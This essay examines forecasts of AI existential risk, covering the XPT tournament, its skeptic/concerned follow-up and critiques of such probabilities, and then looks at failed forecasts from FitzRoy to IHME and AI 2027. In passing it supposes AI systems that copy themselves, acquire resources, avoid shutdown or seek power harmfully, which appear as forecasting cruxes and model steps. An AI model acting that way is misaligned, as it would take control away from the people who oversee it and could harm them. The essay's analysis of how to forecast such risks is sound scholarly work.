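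Those questions also resolved quickly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that in one comparison of superforecasters with other entrants, the average question was open for 214 days. It also cites a study of 25-year forecasts, in which experts still beat a simple extrapolation of past frequencies on some types of question but were much less accurate than over two years or less. Nobody knows how accurate forecasts are over 75 years.

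### The estimates for 2100

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 collected long-run estimates of such risks. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published the median AI forecasts of about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters.

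| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups differed most, in percentage points, on AI. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction.

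The experts were not typical of their fields. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about extinction. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

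The wording of a question can also change people's estimates. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave their answers as odds ("1 in so many") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had views on the subject, but the tournament hadn't tested this.

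### Four months of argument

The organisers paid participants for persuasive explanations as well as good forecasts. The debate lasted four months, but neither group changed the other's views much. Some participants blamed the format, in which they wrote comments to a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

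Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because they faced little risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The first finding could also arise without bias, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses people has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the years before that.

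### The follow-up

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more discussion. It recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Moderators ran about 35 hour-long video calls between members of the two groups and asked each person to summarise the other's view.

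Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Most of the small convergence therefore may not have come from the arguments.

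The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change someone's estimate for 2100. Together with the organisers they came up with about 250 ideas. For the most promising, each participant gave the probability of the event and their estimate of catastrophe if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly good crux with a concerned person who starts at 25%. This person sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event, which would lower their estimate to 6.2%. Without it, their estimate would rise to 29.7%. The two figures have to average out to the starting point:

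(0.20 × 6.2%) + (0.80 × 29.7%) = 25%

The estimates a person might hold after learning whether an event happened, weighted by the probability of each outcome, should average to their current estimate. If they don't, the person should have changed their estimate already. This is one reason strong cruxes are hard to find, since people usually don't expect the events that would greatly change their minds.

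One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a similar group, would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Skeptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would become less worried if it did not. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, leaving about 95% of their disagreement.

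Other cruxes mattered mainly to one group. The concerned participants focused on how research on aligning AI with human wishes would turn out, while the skeptics focused on whether lethal new technologies would appear or an AI would actually seek power in harmful ways. Progress on many AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes for both groups.

Despite the gap between their headline figures, the groups made similar forecasts on some questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. The skeptics saw a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, such as a halving of the population, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. They disagreed about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future,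 and the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

This disagreement reflected different assumptions about how the world works. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The project can't show how often such people would agree in general, because the institute chose participants who strongly disagreed. It does show that people can understand each other's arguments without being persuaded by them.

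### The case against using these numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on such estimates. They don't object to academics making them, but they argue that a government owes people a justification when it limits their freedom, for example by restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

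The first method is to count similar past cases, known as a reference class. A car insurer can look at thousands of drivers in the same city. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people make useful forecasts without clear reference classes. When Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine, its forecasters put the probability at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while commentators were still contradicting one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that unusual events can sometimes be forecast. But the forecasters were looking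 only weeks ahead and could follow the news, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about extinction in 2100.

A forecaster without past cases can still work from a theory. Astronomers can estimate how often a civilisation-ending asteroid will hit the earth by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts. Physics and data from nuclear tests show roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming. Forecasters have no equivalent theory for AI. Some models estimate when AI will match people by assuming it will need about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these models don't address whether people will lose control of it. In the XPT, participants mostly explained their estimates with stories, such as one in which an AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone.

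The last way is to rely on a forecaster's record, which requires feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet by Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, the two would have to answer around a trillion questions before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of having the better Brier score.

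The figure of a trillion questions assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between the questions swamp the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 80,000 are enough. If every question concerns an event with less than a 1% chance, about 800 are enough. An organiser could find that many among industrial accidents and natural disasters, and so detect whether a forecaster exaggerates rare events in general. But nobody can find 800 independent occasions on which AI might end humanity, and skill at judging the risk of dam failures may not carry over to AI.

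Forecasters who get no feedback will also keep any bias they all share. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high because people who worry about it are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict others. That is a reasonable principle for deciding who should justify a policy, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk.

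### Why decisions still need an estimate

A decision about a possible disaster depends on how likely people think it is, even if nobody states a probability. Tetlock and colleagues made this point in an earlier dispute with the statistician Nassim Taleb and others, who favour strong precautions against disasters that could spread through a whole system. Tetlock's group argued that without some judgement of how likely each disaster is, anyone with a frightening story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

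Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements too. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected that "uncertainty cuts both ways", since nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise a risk that nobody can estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader agreed, but thought the policies should also help if the risk were high.

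A rough estimate may be enough when the precaution is cheap. If a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units of money, a one-unit precaution that halves its probability pays for itself when that probability would otherwise be above 0.02%. The skeptics, at 0.12%, and the concerned, at 20%, should therefore both want it. If the precaution costs 50 units, the probability has to be above 1%, so only the concerned should want it. Valuing human extinction in money is dubious, but the example shows why people with very different estimates can support the same modest measures.

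Asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the threats to humanity, the XPT's superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. One of the skeptics in the follow-up said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The estimates matter more for drastic measures such as halting AI development than for decisions like these, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest there.

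Stating forecasts as numbers also shows where people disagree. In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. Their reactions show that they had expected different things in the near future.

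The numbers also expose a mistake. If the first person thinks the attack has a 1% chance, and that extinction would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance, that route alone gives:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

This is one in 100,000, ten times the person's total of one in a million. The slip supports Hickman's argument, because nobody could have found it if the person had only said "very unlikely".

None of this makes the estimates reliable. A government can use them to find out what its advisers disagree about, but it would be a mistake to use a median of 3% in a cost-benefit calculation as if it were an accident rate. Sarma and colleagues add that officials can learn little from a probability alone about whether their actions would change it, which is a reason to ask for estimates under different policies.

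### Partial substitutes for a score

**Short-run indicators.** *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes sets of early-warning questions that can be scored within a few years. Each question should be closely related to the long-run danger but not to the other questions, so that the answers don't all repeat the same information.

Forecasting such indicators well shows that someone understands where AI is heading in the next few years. It doesn't show that their estimate of the danger is right, because nobody can score the link between the indicator and the catastrophe. But others can check whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a skeptic who puts the risk at 1% and would raise it to 3.4% if a warning sign appeared or lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. If the sign appears and the skeptic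 stays at 1%, readers will know that the skeptic didn't respond to the evidence as promised.

Under reciprocal scoring, organisers divide forecasters into two teams and pay each person for coming close to the other team's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) reason in *Reciprocal Scoring* that if you expect the other team to research a question carefully and answer honestly, the best way to match them is to do the same. But the teams could also match without doing any research. If asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, both could answer zero and be paid. The method therefore relies on forecasters believing that at least some of the others will do the work.

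In a randomised experiment on questions with known answers, forecasters paid this way were as accurate as those paid under an ordinary proper score, and both groups did better than one that wasn't held accountable for accuracy. This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but it can't show that people who try hard will be right about 2100, because a team that makes the same mistake as the other team still gets a perfect score.

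The XPT used a version of the method for its long-run questions. The people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the AI experts, the best fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the whole group, but this fifth was only five people. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. Now that the institute has published the medians, future participants could score well by copying them.

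**Models with testable parts.** A forecaster can break the route to catastrophe into steps, estimate each one and multiply. Hadshar lists the first four steps from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which covers the period to 2070:

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
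| Building such AI so that it doesn't seek power is much harder than building a version that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of this AI seeks power and does great harm, for example more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.135

Later steps reduce this to about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe. The first two steps are fairly easy to check. If both came true, the model's risk estimate would rise to nearly 10%, because those steps would no longer be uncertain. That would support Carlsmith's picture of how the technology develops, but it wouldn't test the later steps, which the skeptics in the follow-up doubted most. Only experiments on AI systems, or the disaster itself, could test those.

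Multiplying uncertain estimates makes the overall risk hard to summarise in one number. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when the uncertainty about each step spans several orders of magnitude, and arrives at a best estimate of about 1.6%. In a hypothetical model with three steps, each equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%, the overall risk is below 1% in half of the eight combinations. But the average over all eight is 12.5%, and someone who has to decide without knowing which combination is true should use the average. A modeller should therefore publish both figures and explain how they combined the steps.

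### What near-term accuracy implies

The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each risk by 2100 that it examined. None of the correlations was statistically significant. Accuracy on those questions therefore gives readers little reason to favor the forecasts of either the more worried or the less worried participants.

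Neither side can therefore claim that the better forecasters agree with it. There could still be a weak connection between accuracy and AI risk estimates, because a score on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. One reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that several top performers in Scott Alexander's public forecasting contests gave higher AI risk estimates than the typical superforecaster, but those are only a few cases, and the reader admitted to sharing the high scorers' view.

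On the four questions about what AI models could do, the experts had come closer than the superforecasters, and the experts were also more worried. That is a reason to take their forecasts of AI's abilities more seriously, but much of the disagreement about risk is over what happens after AGI arrives, and a good record on benchmark scores doesn't show who is right about that. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. So if the experts turn out to be right about AGI, the superforecasters should, by their own figures, become more than four times as worried, but the experts will still put the risk six times higher.

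Most of the follow-up's cruxes will resolve by 2030, as will the next large set of XPT questions. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much people should then trust the more accurate side's estimate for 2100. Readers could write down now how much they would change their own estimates if either side proved more accurate, before they know which side it will be.

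## Answering for a failed forecast

Most forecasts can be checked long before 2100, and every forecasting group eventually gets one badly wrong in public. Someone then has to decide whether to stop trusting the forecast, the method behind it or the forecaster. At Britain's first official weather service, officials stopped trusting all three within two years of the founder's death, and sailors and newspaper readers waited up to thirteen years to get back the services they had lost.

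### FitzRoy's storm warnings

In October 1859 a hurricane-force wind drove the modern iron ship *Royal Charter* ashore on Anglesey, and nearly everyone on board died. Robert FitzRoy, who ran the government's meteorological department, believed a warning by telegraph could have saved them. *The history of the British Meteorological Office to 1905* (Burton, 1989) describes the system FitzRoy built. Telegraph clerks around the coast sent him weather readings, and from February 1861 he telegraphed warnings to places where he expected a gale within three days. Harbours then hoisted cones and drums to show whether the gale would come from the north or the south.

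FitzRoy had permission only to issue storm warnings, but in August 1861 he began publishing daily forecasts for the next two days in the newspapers. Peter Moore's *The birth of the weather forecast* recounts that racegoers used them to choose their outfits and that Queen Victoria once sent messengers to ask FitzRoy about a sea crossing. The forecasts were often wrong, and so were some of the warnings. The *Cork Examiner* complained that one warning had arrived twelve hours after the gale was over.

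Most fishermen supported FitzRoy, though some resented losing a day's catch to a false alarm. Several scientists doubted his methods, including Francis Galton, later famous for his work in statistics. FitzRoy suspected that shipowners disliked paying for ships that stayed in harbour, and that some meteorologists wanted to sell forecasts, which he gave away. He took his own life in April 1865, after his health and finances had declined. Burton doubts that the criticism was the only cause.

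The Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for the department, asked a committee made up of Galton, a Board official and a naval officer to investigate. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that their 1866 report recommended ending only the daily forecasts. In the parts a minister read to the House of Commons in July 1867, the committee described the storm warnings as "to a certain degree successful" and "highly prized", and proposed to improve them. It added that if money ran short, the warnings should be the part to postpone. The Met Office, the modern successor to FitzRoy's department, says instead that the report called for an end to all forecasting.

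The last daily forecast appeared in May 1866. The government then asked the Royal Society, the country's leading scientific body, to supervise the department's work. The Society's council agreed, but refused to issue storm warnings until the warnings had a firmer scientific basis. Dry (2007), in *Fishermen and Forecasts*, explains that the Society had wanted the department to collect data until scientists could work out the laws of the weather. The Treasury would not pay for warnings without a strong case, and the Board of Trade suspended them on 7 December 1866, with eight days' notice. The Society was protecting its scientific reputation and the Treasury its budget, but neither had shown that sailors would be better off without the warnings.

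Ports and fishing towns protested the end of the warnings. Parliament received 28 petitions with 1,744 signatures, and in May 1867 a large deputation visited the president of the Board of Trade. The Board told the supervising committee that the committee would lose its grant unless it resumed the warnings. By the end of 1867 some ports were receiving messages again, but only about storms already in progress elsewhere. A sailor who saw the drum had to go to the telegraph office, read the message and work out whether the storm was coming his way. Full warnings returned in 1874 and public forecasts in 1879. Robert Scott, who ran the restored service, wrote in 1887 that its principles were still mainly FitzRoy's.

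### Whether the committee's test was fair

Colonel Sykes, the member of parliament who led the campaign to restore the warnings, quoted the committee's own figures in the 1867 debate.

| Year | Warnings | A gale followed | The wind came from the stated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1862–63 | 160 | 81% | Not quoted |
| 1863–64 | 125 | 68% | 52% |
| 1864–65 | 129 | 75% | 34% |
| All three years | 414 | 75% | 38% |

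A warning counted as a success if a gale followed within two or three days, which is a generous rule. Suppose gales hit a stretch of coast on one winter day in five, and that each day is independent of the last. The chance of at least one gale in three days is then:

1 − 0.8³ = 0.49

Someone who hoisted the drum at random would be right about half the time. We can't judge FitzRoy's 75% without knowing how often gales came, which nobody in the debate mentioned. The figures also leave out gales that arrived without a warning.

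The direction figures are worse. If the 38% is a share of all warnings, the wind came from the stated direction in about half the cases when a gale followed. The signals distinguished only northerly from southerly gales, so guessing would have been about as accurate. FitzRoy complained that the coastal observers did not understand that the signals made only this distinction, which may explain some of the errors.

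The committee also judged each warning at every observing station it covered. If FitzRoy warned a coast with nine stations and only one recorded a gale, the committee counted one success and eight failures. Burton, a meteorologist, rescored some of the warnings by sea area, as the modern Met Office would, counting a warning as a success if any station in the area recorded a gale.

| Warnings recounted | Right, by the committee's method | Right, by sea area |
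|---|---|---|
| Three days in 1863 | 84 of 193 (44%) | 28 of 37 (76%) |
| December 1863 | 236 of 387 (61%) | 68 of 76 (90%) |

Burton's sample is small, and his method overstates FitzRoy's accuracy because it gives full credit for a whole sea area when only one station had a gale. But the committee's method was too harsh, because its observers stood on land, where the wind is usually weaker than at sea. Officials later used the same observers to check the restored service, then stopped because the stations were too sheltered to represent the open sea. FitzRoy had also objected to the observers, but nobody corrected the committee's verdict on him.

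Galton made a separate mistake about FitzRoy's method. He listed the rules he thought the department followed, and calculated how often a forecast that relied on three of them would be right if each rule worked 80% of the time:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

That is correct if the forecast fails whenever any one rule fails. But if the rules describe separate signs of the same gale, such as a falling barometer and a change of wind, each sign makes the others more believable. Suppose the chance of a gale is 50% before any signs appear, and three independent signs, each right 80% of the time, all point to one. The odds of a gale are then 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. FitzRoy's signs were not fully independent, so the true probability was somewhere between the two figures.

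Some of the criticism was sound. FitzRoy had never written down his method clearly enough for a successor to follow, as a former president of the Board of Trade told the Commons. His department had also never inspected its weather stations. When Scott visited them in 1867, he found thermometers under railway station roofs and coated in dust, and clerks who guessed the force of the wind.

The committee was therefore right to demand written rules and regular checks. But the Royal Society also wanted a scientific explanation before anyone used the warnings. A sailor can benefit from a warning that is right more often than chance even if he doesn't know why it works, and a false alarm harms him much less than a shipwreck.

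### Two failures in the pandemic

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, published its first forecast of American COVID-19 deaths on 26 March 2020, and the White House soon cited its work. The institute then revised its forecast repeatedly.

| Date of forecast | Deaths forecast by about the start of August |
|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,000 |
| 2 April | 94,000 |
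| 8 April | 60,000 |
| 4 May | 134,000 |

The actual toll was more than 150,000. The first forecast's range of 38,000 to 162,000 just contained it. The range on 8 April went only up to about 127,000, so the institute had become more confident while its forecast became less accurate.

IHME had taken the curve of deaths from places where the first wave had already peaked, at first only Wuhan, and fitted it to each American state. The curve was symmetrical, so IHME forecast that deaths would fall as fast as they had risen, but in the United States they fell much more slowly. The forecasts also assumed that people would keep their distance until the end of May, and some states reopened earlier. But reopening can't explain the miss in April, because new infections take weeks to cause deaths and the toll passed 60,000 before the end of that month.

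*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared IHME's next-day forecasts of deaths in each state with the number reported. The reported number fell outside the 95% range as much as 70% of the time, when it should have done so about 5% of the time. The ranges in later versions contained the reported number more often, apparently because IHME had widened them, since its central estimates did not improve. On 4 May IHME replaced the method with one that modelled how infection spreads and how people respond when restrictions end.

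Around the end of 2021, the CDC stopped publishing the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's forecasts of cases but kept publishing those of hospital admissions and deaths. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams, for one to four weeks ahead.

Most of the models beat a simple baseline, and the ensembles did best. But the forecasts were least reliable when cases were changing quickly. While the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, the 95% ranges contained the outcome less than half the time. Deaths are easier to forecast because they follow reported cases by several weeks, so modellers can already see many of the infections that will cause them. Case forecasts have no comparable early signal, though they could have given hospitals the most notice.

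### The error in the AI 2027 chart

When the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027* in April 2025, it also published a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. Part of the model extended the trend in METR's task time horizon. That June, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, criticized the model. Before publishing it, titotal let Eli Lifland, one of the model's designers, check the draft for factual errors. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* followed about six months later and acknowledged three main errors.

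| What was wrong | Who found it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The curve on the website's chart did not come from the model | titotal | Readers could take an illustration for a result |
| The code for that curve made growth speed up in the wrong way | The group, months after the critique | The curve ran too high in 2025 |
| The model misjudged how much AI was speeding up research | titotal | Correcting it moved the median nine months later |

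The third error was in the formula for interpolating between two estimates. The group estimated that AI was making research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders existed. To get the halfway point, the code took the square root of the product of these two figures, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to do this only with the gain above normal speed, which was 0.1 and then 7.5. That gives a gain of 0.87, or a speed of 1.87. Applied to earlier years, the faulty formula also implied that AI had slowed research down. Nobody on the team had checked the model against the past before publishing it.

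The group paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. With all their corrections and a few of the group's own, the median date in this part of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The group rejected most of titotal's other criticisms. titotal argued that people should not base life decisions on a model without a strong theory or a successful test behind it, and should choose plans that would still work if the forecast were badly wrong. Lifland replied that some decisions depend on a date even if nobody states one. Someone who starts law school, for example, is assuming that AI will not soon do a lawyer's work. This is a good reason to publish an estimate, but a weaker defence of a chart that looked more exact than the evidence behind it. The group later added a warning that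 the forecast relied heavily on intuition.

The error in the chart made the group's case look weaker. When new AI models landed on the chart's curve in spring 2025, Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, another of the scenario's writers, cited this as support for their forecast. A curve generated by the forecasting model itself would have been lower, so the new AI models would have been ahead of it. Because of the same error, Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade time horizons at the end of 2025 as either a third behind the scenario or on pace with it.

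The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving.

| When they said it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland named the corrections as one reason for his move in July. Newspapers exaggerated the change by reporting that the group had pushed back its date for AGI from 2027. The scenario had used 2027 because it was the single most likely year. The median was later because the group thought AGI might take much longer. The group admitted that it had not displayed its medians prominently, and in November 2025 it added a note to the front page of *AI 2027* explaining the difference (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

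The dates moved earlier again during 2026. In August, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone than AGI, was November 2027. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 35 to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. That is close to Kokotajlo's view before the scenario came out.

The 2025 model's formula was wrong whatever happens in 2027, and the group based its new dates on evidence that did not exist when it built that model. The new dates therefore don't show that the model was right, and if AGI does arrive in 2027, the forecast will have been right partly by accident.

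### Four kinds of failure

A wrong forecast may come from bad luck, a bad model or bad faith. People may also disagree about whether a forecast was wrong because nobody can check the claim. Each of these four cases calls for a different response.

| Failure | Evidence for it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | The forecaster's other forecasts come true about as often as stated | Keep using the method, and count the miss |
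| Bad model | There are too many misses, they lean in one direction, or the model fails on past data | Withdraw the forecasts that depend on it until someone has repaired and tested it |
| Bad faith | The forecaster altered old forecasts, hid misses or told different audiences different things | Stop relying on the forecaster, after hearing their reply |
| Uncheckable claim | Fair judges reach opposite verdicts because the wording allows both | Give no credit or blame, and ask for a version that can be graded |

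A single miss rarely shows whether a forecaster had bad luck or a bad model, but a set of forecasts can. Suppose a forecaster publishes 20 ranges, each meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time. If they do, and the outcomes are independent, about four will miss, and the chance of eight or more misses is only 3%. If the ranges contain the outcome only half the time, that chance is 87%. Eight misses is therefore a reasonable threshold for suspecting the model. AI forecasts often miss for a shared reason, so a judge should group related questions before counting.

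IHME's April forecasts failed because the model was bad. Far too many outcomes fell outside its ranges, even a day ahead. The case forecasts failed for the same reason, but only at certain times. The *AI 2027* model had coding errors and weak assumptions, but the group showed little sign of bad faith. It had offered money for finding mistakes, and it then published a correction that weakened its headline claim. FitzRoy's daily forecasts could not be fully checked, because they described the weather across a whole district in one or two words, and he and the committee disagreed even about how to count a gale.

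### Rules for losing authority and regaining it

A forecasting group or its sponsor could adopt four rules before the first result comes in.

1. **Set the limit in advance.** Say which forecasts count, what counts as a hit, which baseline they must beat and how many misses are too many. Include a separate limit for the periods when users most need the forecast.
2. **Withdraw the failed product first.** Keep the group's other forecasts if they still meet their own limits. Proven bad faith is the exception, because it casts doubt on everything the forecaster publishes.
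3. **Publish an explanation by a fixed date.** Give the old and corrected figures, say who found the fault, and state which of the four kinds of failure it was. If the cause is unknown, say so.
4. **Offer a way back.** Let the forecaster go on making the forecasts under a clear "experimental" label or in a sealed archive, and restore them once they meet the original limit. Judge any replacement by the same test.

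People can check parts of a long-range forecast, and explain any errors, before its target date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published "Bio Anchors", which used the amount of computation AGI might need to estimate when it would arrive, with a median of about 2053. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that her guesses about that amount still look reasonable, and so looks for the fault in her other assumptions. It uses a comparison of a later version of the model with data from 2020 to 2025.

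FitzRoy's case shows why the limit has to define a hit. With a pass mark of 70%, the warnings of December 1863 would fail by the committee's method and pass by Burton's. The second rule would have led to roughly what the committee proposed, dropping the daily forecasts and keeping the storm warnings. Under the fourth rule, the staff could have kept making daily forecasts privately and compared them with the weather, as the US Weather Bureau did with its rain probabilities a century later. Instead, the supervising committee restored the warnings in stages under political pressure, and neither sailors nor scientists learned how skilful the warnings were.

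For IHME, a limit on next-day misses would have shown the fault within days. Withdrawing the forecast at once would have left officials with few alternatives in April 2020, and they might have turned to something worse. The institute could have kept its short forecasts with wider ranges and taken down the total for August, which depended most on the shape of the curve. It publicly replaced the model within six weeks. The hub later included forecasts from the new model, so readers could compare them with rivals' forecasts.

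The CDC's decision fits the second rule better than the other cases do. The CDC dropped one product and kept the rest, whereas the Harvard Economic Service closed during the Depression. A limit based only on average skill would have missed the problem, because most case forecasts beat the baseline overall. A separate limit for weeks when cases were rising would have caught it during the winter wave of 2020, about a year before the CDC acted.

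The AI Futures Project followed parts of the second and third rules without having written them down. It replaced the faulty model in December 2025, kept forecasting, and explained the errors in detail, though slowly. It had set no limit in advance, and it needs one now. Its replacement model gave the 2026 speed-up almost no chance, and the group published several possible reasons but couldn't settle on one. By these rules, it should mark the model's dates as experimental until the model has passed a test. The group could publish 80% ranges for 20 measurements due by the end of 2027, such as coding speed-ups, company revenue and METR's time horizons, and put forecasts that are likely to miss together in the same group. It could also say now how many misses would make it withdraw the model again.
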